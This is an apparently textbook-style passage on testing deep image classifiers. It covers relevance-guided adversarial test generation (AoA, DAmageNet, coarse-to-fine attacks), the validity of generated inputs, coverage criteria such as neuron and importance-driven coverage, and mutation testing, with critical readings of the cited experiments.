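An explanation attack follows the gradient of the relevance map with respect to the input. A tester can use the same gradient to make the network misclassify inputs. If a small change removes the relevance that supports the correct class, the network may choose another class, and the changed input becomes a candidate test case.

### When a generated input is a usable test

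A generated input is useful to a tester if the network gets it wrong, the tester knows the correct answer, and something like it could occur in use.

Ordinary programs often reject unsuitable inputs, as a square-root function does with a negative number, but a network trained to classify animals labels a photograph of a car as an animal. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) therefore call an input valid if a person who knows the field can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid input need not be realistic, because a digitally altered image of a dog can look very odd and still be recognisable as a dog.

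Adversarial generation starts from an image with a known label and uses that label as the test oracle, assuming that a small change preserves it. In the small network, the attack moves (2, 1) to (2.3, 0.7), where the network outputs B. If the correct class is A whenever x2 is positive, this is a real error. If instead the correct class is A only where x1 is less than 3.1·x2, then (2, 1) still belongs to A, but (2.3, 0.7) belongs to B because 2.3 is greater than 3.1 × 0.7 = 2.17. In that case the test reports an error even though the network is right.

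Riccio and Tonella checked the assumption with 220 people and five generators. Each generator started from images of one class (the digit 5 or a pizza) and altered them until a network misclassified them. Two people judged each altered image. The table shows how many of the valid images kept their label, excluding those on which the two people disagreed.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | ImageNet |
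|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: patches and brightness | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: faint noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The internal code of an image generator | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of an image generator | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves that draw a digit | 93% | 9% | not tested |

On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average. Sinvad's images looked like real house numbers but usually showed a different number. Even with DLFuzz, half the images lost their label, probably because small, blurred house numbers are hard to read even before any changes. The ImageNet figures are based on at most 20 images per generator.

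### Lowering the relevance of the correct class

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) introduces *Attack on Attention* (AoA), a method for generating adversarial examples intended to transfer to networks the attacker has never seen. Here "attention" means the relevance map, not the attention layers of a transformer. The researchers noticed that relevance maps of the same image look similar across networks of different design, and reasoned that a change that disrupts the map in one network should disrupt the maps in others too.

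The maps come from softmax-gradient LRP. This variant starts the backward pass with positive relevance for the chosen class and negative relevance for its competitors, so the map shows what separates that class from the rest. Write h(x, c) for the map of class c, y for the correct class, s for the class with the second-highest probability, and ‖h‖₁ for the sum of the absolute relevances. Chen and colleagues tried four losses, each of which the attack minimises:

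- *Suppress* is ‖h(x, y)‖₁, the size of the correct class's map.
- *Distract* is minus the difference between the current map and the original one, after scaling each to a maximum of 1. It drives relevance to other parts of the image.
- *Boundary* is ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − ‖h(x, s)‖₁.
- *Log boundary* is log ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, s)‖₁.

The final version combines the log boundary loss with J, the ordinary classification loss that PGD raises:

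L_AoA = log ‖h(x, y)‖₁ − log ‖h(x, s)‖₁ − λ·J(x, y).

The attack uses λ = 1,000 so that the two parts vary by similar amounts. In each round, the program computes the gradient of L_AoA with respect to the pixels, divides it by its average absolute value, and moves the image two brightness steps against it. No pixel value may move more than 25.5 steps from its original. The attack stops when the root-mean-square change exceeds 7 steps, after about ten rounds.

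Whether such an attack works can depend on the propagation rule. In the small network, as in an earlier section, the score for A is h1 and the score for B is 2·h2. Under the positive-only rule, the maps at (2, 1) are (2, 1) for A and (2, 0) for B, and their sizes, 3 and 2, equal the scores. The log boundary loss is log 3 − log 2 = 0.41, and it reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary. Its gradient is (−0.67, 1.33), so the attack raises x1 and lowers x2, just as FGSM does. Under the basic rule, the maps are (2, 1) for A and (4, −2) for B. Wherever x1 is larger than x2 and both are positive, B's map is exactly twice the size of A's, so the loss is constant, its gradient is zero, and the attack cannot start.

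The positive-only result applies to any rule that conserves relevance and never makes it negative. Under such a rule, the size of a map equals the score, so attacking the map's size is the same as attacking the score. Softmax-gradient LRP mixes positive and negative relevance, so the size of its maps also depends on where the evidence lies.

### What the map adds to a gradient attack

Chen and colleagues compared their losses with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner loss, stopping every attack at the same amount of change to the image. They generated the adversarial examples on ResNet50, using 1,000 images in five batches. The table shows the share of these examples that fooled other networks.

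| Loss | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | Inception V3 | NASNet-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 67.8% | 54.2% | 38.7% | 28.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 66.6% | 54.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |
| Suppress | 66.8% | 57.2% | 43.9% | 33.0% |
| Distract | 67.1% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 31.0% |
| Boundary | 50.2% | 49.8% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| Log boundary | 74.9% | 64.2% | 50.1% | 36.3% |
| AoA (log boundary plus J) | 78.7% | 64.9% | 53.3% | 41.0% |

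The log boundary loss beat PGD by 7 to 12 percentage points on all seven networks tested, and adding J gained another 1 to 5 points. Since the attacks changed the inputs by the same amount, this is good evidence that AoA transfers better than the two standard attacks.

These results are weaker evidence that relevance explains AoA's success. The plain boundary loss also uses relevance, yet it did worse than PGD on every network. The improvement came from taking logarithms, and Chen and colleagues did not try a similar rescaling of the class scores. PGD also matched AoA on Inception V3 without using relevance. Averaging the gradient over several darkened copies of the image, an existing technique, raised PGD's success rate from 38.7% to 53.0%, and combining this technique with AoA gave 66.1%. The network on which the attacker makes the examples mattered even more. Examples made with plain PGD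 on VGG19 fooled Inception V3 71.8% of the time.

Each round of AoA also takes more computation than a round of PGD. PGD needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas AoA computes two relevance maps and then differentiates through that computation. Chen and colleagues report no running times.

### The DAmageNet test set

Chen and colleagues then attacked VGG19 with AoA and the darkened copies, using all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. They published the results as *DAmageNet*, a ready-made test set that needs no access to the network under test. The images differ from the originals by 7.23 brightness steps on average (root mean square). The table shows error rates for some of the 19 networks they tested.

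| Network | ImageNet | DAmageNet | DAmageNet after JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 (the network attacked) | 38.6% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| ResNet50 | 36.7% | 93.9% | 91.9% |
| Inception V3 | 22.5% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| NASNet-Large | 17.8% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 22.9% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Inception-ResNet V2, trained on attacks from several networks | 20.4% | 70.7% | 71.1% |
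| ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 32.2% | 35.4% | 36.3% |

All 13 undefended networks misclassified more than 86% of the images. These rates include images that the networks would have misclassified without the attack, but the attack accounts for at least 68 percentage points of NASNet-Large's error rate.

ResNeXt-101, in the last row, is an exception to the paper's summary, which puts the error rate of adversarially trained networks above 70%. Its error rate was only 3.2 percentage points higher than on clean images. Its developers trained it on multi-step PGD, while those of the other defended networks used single-step attacks. This probably explains most of the difference.

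A fixed test set takes little computation to run and makes networks easy to compare, but it cannot adapt to the network under test. An attack aimed at ResNeXt-101 itself could cause far more errors, so a low error rate on DAmageNet is weak evidence of robustness. Chen and colleagues say people can easily recognise the images, which is plausible for changes of this size, but they did not have anyone relabel them.

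### Attacking a classifier that decides in two stages

A *coarse-to-fine classifier* first chooses a broad category, such as "bird", and then passes the image to a second network that identifies the type of bird. In *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers*, Heidarizadeh, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) use LRP to attack each stage separately. The coarse attack must change the category, while the fine attack must change the specific label without changing the category, so the tester knows which stage failed.

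At either stage, the loss is

L = ‖R⁺(y)‖₁ − ‖R⁻(y)‖₁ − ‖R⁺(s)‖₁ + ‖R⁻(s)‖₁,

where R⁺ and R⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a relevance map, y is the original label and s is the runner-up. Minimising it should move relevance from the original label to its rival.

As written, however, the paper's formulas make L zero for every image, which leaves nothing to minimise. They start each backward pass with a relevance of 1 and use the positive-only rule, with a related rule at the pixels. Both rules conserve relevance, so the positive part of any map minus its negative part is always 1, and L is 1 − 1 = 0. In the small network, the maps at (2, 1) would be (0.67, 0.33) for A and (1, 0) for B, and both add up to 1. Since the reported attack works, the program must differ from the formulas. If it starts from the class scores, for example, L is the original label's lead, and the attack resembles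 an ordinary attack on the output.

Heidarizadeh and colleagues tested VGG-16 networks on 393 ImageNet classes in eight categories, with 1,000 validation images. They adapted PGD and *DeepFool* to the same two stages. *DeepFool* searches for the smallest change that moves an image across a decision boundary. Below, the size of a change is its L2 length divided by the L2 length of the image.

| Attack | Coarse label changed | Size | Fine label changed | Size |
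|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, limit of 10 brightness steps | 87.1% | 2.9% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Relevance, limit of 40 brightness steps | 99.3% | 4.1% | 100% | 1.5% |
| PGD | 100% | 2.6% | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 0.45% | 100% | 0.2% |

The relevance attack is the weakest of the three at finding errors on coarse labels, and on fine labels DeepFool matches or beats it with much smaller changes. Heidarizadeh and colleagues value the relevance attack because its changes are easier to interpret, and they do not claim that it finds errors better. In one photograph of a car, the relevance moved from the car to the person inside, and the category changed from "vehicle" to "clothes". The evidence for this benefit consists of LRP maps, which the attack was designed to alter, so it would be more convincing if covering the person restored the original category.

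### Changing relevant inputs during training

Relevance can also guide the creation of extra training data. Tomani and Cremers (2022), in *CHALLENGER*, compute LRP maps with the epsilon rule during training and alter each batch as follows:

1. Pick one of the network's highest-scoring classes at random and compute its relevance map.
2. Select either the inputs with the highest relevance or those with the lowest, again at random.
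3. Lower the selected inputs by a fixed amount in a quarter of the examples, raise them in another quarter, and leave the other half unchanged.
4. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.

At (2, 1), the basic rule gives x1 a relevance of −2 and x2 a relevance of 3. Lowering x2, which has the highest relevance, or raising x1, which has the lowest, moves the input towards the boundary. The opposite changes move it away. CHALLENGER makes both kinds of change, so its examples are more varied than adversarial ones and often easier to classify.

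The benefit was greatest when training data was scarce. With 30 handwritten digits for training, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 71.1%. With full datasets, it rose from 80.0% to 81.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 67.4% on the Reuters news articles. None of these networks had the usual safeguards against overfitting. The network for heart recordings did have them, and its gain was about one point or less, within the margin of error.

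Tomani and Cremers included a control that the attack papers lack. When they altered randomly chosen inputs instead of relevant ones, accuracy hardly improved, so the choice of inputs matters. They did not try choosing inputs by gradient, so it is unclear whether LRP is needed. CHALLENGER also achieved higher accuracy than training on FGSM and PGD examples, but the comparison used only unaltered data, and adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy on such data. The experiment did not measure robust accuracy, since the trained networks were never attacked.

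### Inputs that a system may never meet

The main objection to pixel-level attacks, whether or not they use relevance, is that the inputs they produce may never occur in practice. Riccio and Tonella argue that such fine-tuned noise is hard to find in the real world unless the camera malfunctions, so these inputs are better suited to testing security than normal operation. A team that focuses on fixing errors caused by adversarial noise may overlook errors that rain or unusual clothing would cause.

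*XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) also uses explanations to guide changes to an input, but it changes something more meaningful than pixels. For a handwritten digit, it converts the image into curves, computes a heatmap, and moves a curve's control point near a highlighted area, which slightly changes the digit's shape. For film reviews it changes words, and for driver-assistance systems it changes the bends of a simulated road. The heatmaps come from methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM++, not LRP.

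DeepJanus is a fair comparison because it makes the same kinds of change, but at random places. XMutant found up to 125% more failures for digits, 208% more for reviews and 27% more for driving, and found them up to seven times as fast. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can make the search for errors more efficient. Human judges considered about 90% of the failing inputs valid, but only about 70% had kept their label, so a tester would still have to check them.

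### Keeping tests close to the training data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, build a measure of plausibility into the search. They train a *variational autoencoder* on the same data as the network under test. This is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the probability p(x) it assigns to an image indicates how typical that image is. They set a threshold for handwritten digits by using pictures of clothing as examples of invalid inputs.

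By this measure, 42% of the tests from three existing generators were invalid on average. Dola and colleagues then changed the objective of one of them, DeepXplore, to

original objective + λ·p(x),

and accepted only inputs above the threshold. From 200 starting images for each of four digit classifiers, this produced 191 valid tests in total, compared with 36 from the unmodified generator. Across digits and house numbers, the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. The extra term would fit any generator that follows a gradient, including AoA, though they tested it only with DeepXplore.

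The same kind of model guided the search and checked the results, so the success depends on how accurate those checks are. When Dola and colleagues switched to another generative model, it rejected all of DLFuzz's digits, whereas the autoencoder had accepted most of them. Riccio and Tonella asked people to assess DLFuzz digits, and the assessors recognised every digit on which they agreed. The autoencoder accepted only 37% of the same set. It made the opposite mistake on ImageNet, where it accepted all of Sinvad's pictures, although people rejected 40% of those they agreed on. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports much better results from combining several image measures and asking people to label selected examples.

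A typical image can also have the wrong label. The autoencoder accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9% of the valid ones had kept their label. For this reason, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used 364 human judges instead of automatic validators.

### Tests from diffusion models

A *diffusion model* generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) use one to make realistic test images in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*. Their method, HyNeA, first generates an ordinary image. It then attaches a small auxiliary network to the diffusion model and adjusts that network's weights until the classifier under test gives a chosen wrong answer, while penalizing differences from the first image. HyNeA follows a gradient much as PGD does, but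 it changes how the image is generated instead of changing the pixels directly. It does not use a relevance map.

HyNeA changed the tested network's answer every time, for object classes, facial attributes and objects in driving scenes. An ImageNet test took 64 to 98 seconds on average, depending on the classifier. People judged that 79% of its ImageNet images had kept their label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based generator, and 29% for Mimicry, which uses an older kind of image model. In this small study, 20 people rated 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench. Nobody checked whether the faces or driving scenes had kept their labels, which matters because the network is right to change its answer if, for example, a smile has become a neutral expression.

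*DILLEMA* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a language model to alter existing pictures. Only 1 of 300 altered ImageNet images no longer matched its label. In driving scenes, pedestrians remained in the picture in only 11 of the 13 cases on which the judges agreed, a worrying rate for a test of pedestrian detection.

The ImageNet figure is not comparable with HyNeA's, because the 300 images were sampled from everything DILLEMA generated, not just the images that caused errors. Images that no longer match their label are more common among apparent errors than among all generated images. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generated images no longer match their label, and the network correctly changes its answer for all 10. If it errs on 5% of the other 990, the tester sees about 60 apparent errors, and one in six is a false alarm.

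## Using relevance to measure how thorough a test set is

Testers need a way to tell when they have enough inputs. Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks, so researchers have proposed *coverage criteria* that count neurons instead of lines of code. One of these criteria uses LRP to decide which neurons to count.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017 together with their test generator, DeepXplore. It is the share of neurons that at least one test activates strongly enough. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, write it as

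coverage(T, t) = |{ n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T }| / |N|,

where T is the test set, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold. Programs often rescale the activations in each layer to lie between 0 and 1 first.

With t = 0 and no rescaling, the single test (2, 1) gives the small network full neuron coverage because it activates both hidden neurons. But the test misses the fault described in the first section, where the output weight on h2 is −0.5 instead of −2, because the faulty network also outputs A for this input.

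A higher threshold makes full coverage harder to reach, but nothing in the network determines the right threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage in eight networks with sets of 100 unaltered images. Coverage averaged 86% at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75.

*DeepGauge*, a family of criteria that Lei Ma and colleagues published in 2018, mostly replaces the threshold with the range of activations that each neuron had on the training data. Suppose the small network's training inputs were (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 4) and (7, 0). Then h1 had activations of 1, 1, 4 and 7, and h2 had 0, 1, 0 and 7. The table applies the criteria to a test set containing (2, 1) and (8, 1), for which the hidden neurons output (3, 1) and (9, 7).

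| Criterion | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | Neurons that some test activates | 100% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 2 | Equal sections of each neuron's training range that some test reaches | 75% |
| Boundary coverage | Regions above and below each neuron's training range that some test reaches | 25% |
| Strong activation coverage | Neurons that some test pushes above their training range | 50% |
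| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Neurons that are the most active in their layer for some test | 50% |

Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced *surprise adequacy* in 2019. It scores each test input by how unusual a layer's activations, taken together, are compared with those for the training data, using either a distance or an estimated likelihood. To measure coverage, the tester divides the range of scores into buckets and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test input.

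### From active neurons to relevant ones

Gerasimou and colleagues object that a neuron's activation does not show how it affects the decision. A strongly active neuron may support an incorrect class. For example, at (2, 1), h2 counts towards neuron coverage just as h1 does, although h2 lowers the score for A.

Their method, *DeepImportance*, therefore selects neurons by relevance and measures *importance-driven coverage* in one layer, usually the last hidden one. It works as follows:

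1. Run LRP with the epsilon rule on every training input and record the relevance of each neuron in the layer.
2. Add up each neuron's relevance over the training set and keep the m neurons with the highest totals.
3. Sort the training activations of each selected neuron into clusters of similar values.
4. Form all combinations that contain one cluster from each selected neuron.
5. Assign each test input to the combination whose cluster centres are closest to its activations.

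The coverage is the number of combinations that the test set reaches, divided by the number that exist.

The clustering algorithm, *k-means*, needs to know how many clusters to make. DeepImportance tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best *silhouette score*, the average over all activations of

(B − A) / max(A, B),

where A is an activation's average distance to the others in its own cluster and B is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the clusters are compact and well separated. In the example, the training activations of h1 form the clusters {1, 1} and {4, 7}. For the activation 7, A is 3 and B is 6, which gives 0.5. The average over all four activations is 0.625. Splitting 4 and 7 into separate clusters would lower it to 0.5, if clusters with a single member score zero, so h1 keeps two clusters.

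Its cluster centres are 1 and 5.5, and activations below 3.25 are closer to the lower one. The clusters of h2 are {0, 0, 1} and {7}, with a dividing line at 3.67. With m = 2 there are four combinations, and a tester could reach them as follows:

| Test input | Activations | Combination | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | h1 low, h2 low | 25% |
| (1, 4) | 5 and 0 | h1 high, h2 low | 50% |
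| (8, 1) | 9 and 7 | h1 high, h2 high | 75% |

The remaining combination, h1 low and h2 high, requires x1 + x2 to be below 3.25 and x1 − x2 to be above 3.67, which is possible only if x2 is negative. If the inputs were pixel brightnesses, no valid image could produce this combination, and coverage could not exceed 75%. Code has the same problem when no input can reach some statement, but a programmer can often discover this by reading the program. In a large network, a tester who sees 47% coverage cannot tell how much of the remaining 53% is reachable.

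Ranking neurons by relevance also has weaknesses. Under the basic rule, the relevances of h1 over the four training inputs add up to 13 and those of h2 to −16. If the program ranks neurons by these signed sums, h2 comes last, even though its influence is larger in magnitude. A neuron can also rank high even if another neuron cancels its effect. In the extended network from the section on faithfulness, h3 and h4 respond identically to a third input and have output weights of 1 and −1, so together they never affect the score. With x3 = 2, the relevances of the four hidden neurons at (2, 1) are 3, −2, 2 and −2, so h3 ranks second although h4 cancels its effect.

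### How fast the combinations multiply

With two clusters per neuron, six neurons give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In most of Gerasimou and colleagues' experiments, each neuron had two to four clusters, so six neurons gave between 64 and 486 combinations, and twelve gave between 4,096 and 69,984. A test set of 10,000 images can cover at most about 14% of 69,984 combinations, because each image reaches only one.

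Using the whole layer is infeasible. LeNet-5, a classifier for handwritten digits, has 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. Two clusters per neuron would give 2⁸⁴, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵, combinations. Reaching each combination once would take about 600 million years at a billion images per second.

The tester therefore has to choose m, which largely determines the result. For one test set on LeNet-4, a smaller digit classifier, coverage fell from 65.8% to 18.1% when m rose from 6 to 10. Gerasimou and colleagues suggest a large m for safety-critical systems, where testers can justify the extra effort. Coverage also depends on the layer. On LeNet-4 with m = 4, the same images covered 33.9% of the combinations in the first convolutional layer and 86.0% in the last hidden layer. A coverage figure can't be interpreted unless the tester also states m and the layer.

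### What the experiments measured

Gerasimou and colleagues tested DeepImportance on three LeNet digit classifiers, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, and Dave-2, a network from Nvidia that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image.

They first checked whether the selected neurons matter by changing up to 10% of the pixels in each image, choosing those with the highest relevance, and measuring how far the neurons' activations moved. On LeNet-5, the activations of the six selected neurons moved an average distance of 4.18, compared with 0.93 for six random neurons. On Dave-2, with eight neurons, the distances were 2.83 and 1.16. The selection is clearly better than chance, but relevant neurons also tend to be active ones. The experiment did not include the most active neurons as a comparison, so it can't show that relevance is a better guide than activation, which was the reason for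 using LRP.

The next experiment tested whether meaningful changes affect coverage more than arbitrary ones. The researchers made two noisy copies of each test set and added each copy to the original set. One copy had noise on the 2% of pixels with the highest relevance, and the other had noise on the same number of random pixels. The table shows average coverage over five runs with m = 6.

| Network | Original set | With noise on random pixels | With noise on relevant pixels | Standard deviation (points) |
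|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 34.6% | 38.0% | 38.8% | 2.2–2.5 |
| LeNet-4 | 58.8% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 2.7 |
| LeNet-5 | 47.0% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 2.8–3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 29.4% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 1.3–1.5 |
| Dave-2 | 19.1% | 26.0% | 28.5% | 0.7–1.1 |

For LeNet-5, the gap between the two kinds of noise is one percentage point. If the runs were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 1.8 points, so chance could easily produce it. For Dave-2, the gap is 2.5 points, more than three times its standard error. Relevant noise also gave higher coverage for every network and every value of m. This consistency is better evidence than any single row, though the rows for one network are not independent because they share the same images. If each run used the same selected neurons for both kinds of noise, the gaps may also vary less between runs than the standard deviations imply.

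The experiment is evidence of a small effect in the expected direction. Most of the older criteria reacted more to random noise than to relevant noise, except on LeNet-1. But LRP chose both the neurons and the pixels, so some link between them was likely from the start. The experiment also does not show that the set with higher coverage finds more faults.

Gerasimou and colleagues used adversarial examples to gather evidence about faults. They extended the MNIST test set either with noisy images, which the networks still classified with 97.4% accuracy on average, or with adversarial examples from one of four attacks. The table shows coverage for LeNet-5. The *basic iterative method* applies FGSM in several small steps.

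| Added to the test set | Importance-driven, m = 6 | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Surprise (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.0% | 75.3% | 69.2% | 13.8% | 54.9% |
| Noise | 48.1% | 75.3% | 71.5% | 13.8% | 57.3% |
| FGSM | 51.6% | 75.3% | 79.6% | 71.3% | 83.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 51.6% | 84.7% | 76.1% | 83.2% | 74.3% |
| JSMA | 49.8% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 21.1% | 85.7% |
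| Carlini–Wagner | 49.8% | 75.3% | 70.6% | 13.8% | 61.2% |

Importance-driven coverage rose more with every attack than with noise. Other criteria changed far more with FGSM, but strong activation coverage did not change with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps its changes to the input as small as possible. The published results for this experiment give no standard deviations. If they were near 3 points, as in the noise comparison, the difference between 48.1% and 49.8% would be much smaller than one standard deviation. The experiment also covers only the three LeNets, not the CIFAR-10 network or Dave-2.

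### Does higher coverage mean more faults found?

Gerasimou and colleagues conclude from these figures that importance-driven coverage can detect misbehaviour. Their critics' main objection to such evidence is that a measure that rises when someone adds adversarial examples may still not help anyone find a fault. Adversarial examples are unusual inputs, and almost any unusual input can produce new activations.

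In the small network, too, the inputs that reveal errors are not always the ones that increase coverage. If the correct class is again A whenever x2 is positive, the network misclassifies the adversarial example (2.3, 0.7). Adding this example leaves coverage at 25%, because its activations of 3 and 1.6 belong to the same combination as those of (2, 1). Adding (1, 4), which the network classifies correctly, doubles coverage to 50%.

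In 2019, Zenan Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, including the parts that ordinary tests already reach. A coverage-guided generator may therefore find errors because it searches for adversarial inputs rather than because it increases coverage.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by raising neuron coverage. They added a term to PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack that spreads activation more evenly over the neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They computed 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success rate, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only 2 were both positive and strong (at least 0.7), while 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to concentrate the network's predictions on fewer classes.

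The experiment's design partly explains this result. The attack has to balance the new term against its original aim, so giving the term more weight usually makes the attack succeed less often. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence about using it to measure existing tests.

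Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, for a total of 100 networks. One of their robustness measures was the *CLEVER score*, an estimate of how much an input can change before an adversarial example becomes possible. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29.

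They used the same original test set for every network trained on the same data, so this correlation does not show which of two test sets would find more faults in one network. Their retraining experiment is closer to a tester's situation. Adding the attacked images to the test set raised coverage by different amounts, but larger increases in coverage did not go with larger gains in robustness from retraining. The only significant correlation, for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, was negative.

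Shenao Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with *DeepHunter*, a program that alters images repeatedly and uses coverage to guide the search. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the study with more data and larger networks, nine in all. They confirmed that gradient-based attacks find errors more effectively than DeepHunter. They also retrained some networks on generated images that had raised coverage and others on generated images that had not, and found no significant difference in the networks' quality.

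### Natural errors grouped into faults

Most of these studies measure faults with adversarial examples, the practice that critics object to in the original papers. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used natural errors instead. They also argue that testers should not simply count wrong answers. If a network misreads fifty very similar sevens, the errors probably come from a single problem.

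To estimate the number of distinct faults, they collected all the images a network misclassified and described each by 512 features from VGG-16, together with its correct and predicted classes. They reduced the number of dimensions and grouped the images with an algorithm that looks for dense regions. They counted each group as one fault, which gave 85 faults in a LeNet-5 for MNIST and 187 in a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10. To check the groups, they retrained networks on 85% of a group's images and tested them on the remaining 15%, expecting accuracy to improve if the errors had a common cause.

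They then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared coverage with the number of faults each set revealed. For seven criteria, including neuron coverage, four DeepGauge criteria and two forms of surprise coverage, they found no consistent relationship. A few correlations were significant, but some had opposite signs. For LeNet-1, boundary coverage correlated with faults at −0.30 in sets of 100 images and at 0.32 in sets of 200. With 35 correlations per network, one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

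A measure that ignores the network did better. *Geometric diversity* represents each test image by its VGG-16 features and computes

G = det(V·Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds the features of one image. G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span, so similar images give a small value. Its correlation with faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 for the four combinations of network and data on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10's 12-layer network. This is consistent but weak.

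The same VGG-16 features define both diversity and faults, which alone could make the two correlate. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, not just the misclassified ones, and counted how many groups each test set reached. This count had no significant positive correlation with faults, so a wide spread of images does not automatically reach more fault groups.

### Mutated networks as a check

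Testers of ordinary software have another way to judge a test set, called *mutation testing*. They make many copies of a program, put a deliberate fault into each, and count how many of these *mutants* the tests expose. A test exposes, or "kills", a mutant if the mutant gives a different result from the original program on that test.

The small network with an output weight of −0.5 is such a mutant. The test (4, 1) kills it because the answer changes from B to A, but (2, 1) does not kill it. Another mutant has an output weight of −2.5. At (2, 1) its score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer is still A. At (2.2, 0.8) the original network's score is 0.2 and the mutant's is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so this test kills the mutant. The original network classifies (2.2, 0.8) correctly, and the point belongs to the same combination of clusters as (2, 1). It is a better test because it lies closer to the decision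 boundary, but importance-driven coverage does not measure that distance.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, observed something similar in a real network. They examined *Neural Coverage* (NLC), a 2023 criterion by Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues that measures how widely the activations in each layer vary, alone and together. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that images with small adversarial changes reveal few faults if the changes do not alter the network's answers, so they judged criteria partly by whether they gave such images a low score. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier with a tool that imitates developers' mistakes. The original test set killed 44 of them and the altered images killed 46.

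The difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are much worse. The experiment compares two test sets and does not test whether any criterion's coverage scores correlate with the number of mutants killed.

Kim and colleagues also argue that adding tests should never lower a coverage measure, that the order of the tests should not matter, and that the measure should have a known maximum so that testers can set a goal. NLC meets none of these requirements. If a neuron's activations are 10 and −10, their variance is 100, but adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this drop by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the ImageNet test set 20 times, the lowest NLC score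 for VGG-16 was 10.4% below the highest.

Importance-driven coverage meets these requirements because it measures what share of a fixed list of combinations the tests reach. Its nominal maximum is 100%, but the real maximum may be lower if some combinations are unreachable.

### The case for keeping coverage

Kim and colleagues, who include two of the inventors of surprise adequacy, want to keep coverage. They think it differs from the ability to reveal faults, and that Yuan and colleagues were wrong to judge it by that ability. A test set containing only extreme cases can expose many faults and still leave ordinary inputs untested, and a low coverage score would then be correct. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless either. They point out that studies of ordinary software have also questioned whether tests with higher code coverage find more faults, yet testers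 still use code coverage.

This defence is less convincing for networks than for programs. A programmer who sees an unexecuted statement can read it, work out what input would reach it, and decide whether that input matters. But if a network's coverage report shows that no test has combined a low activation of one neuron with a high activation of another, the tester doesn't know what kind of picture is missing.

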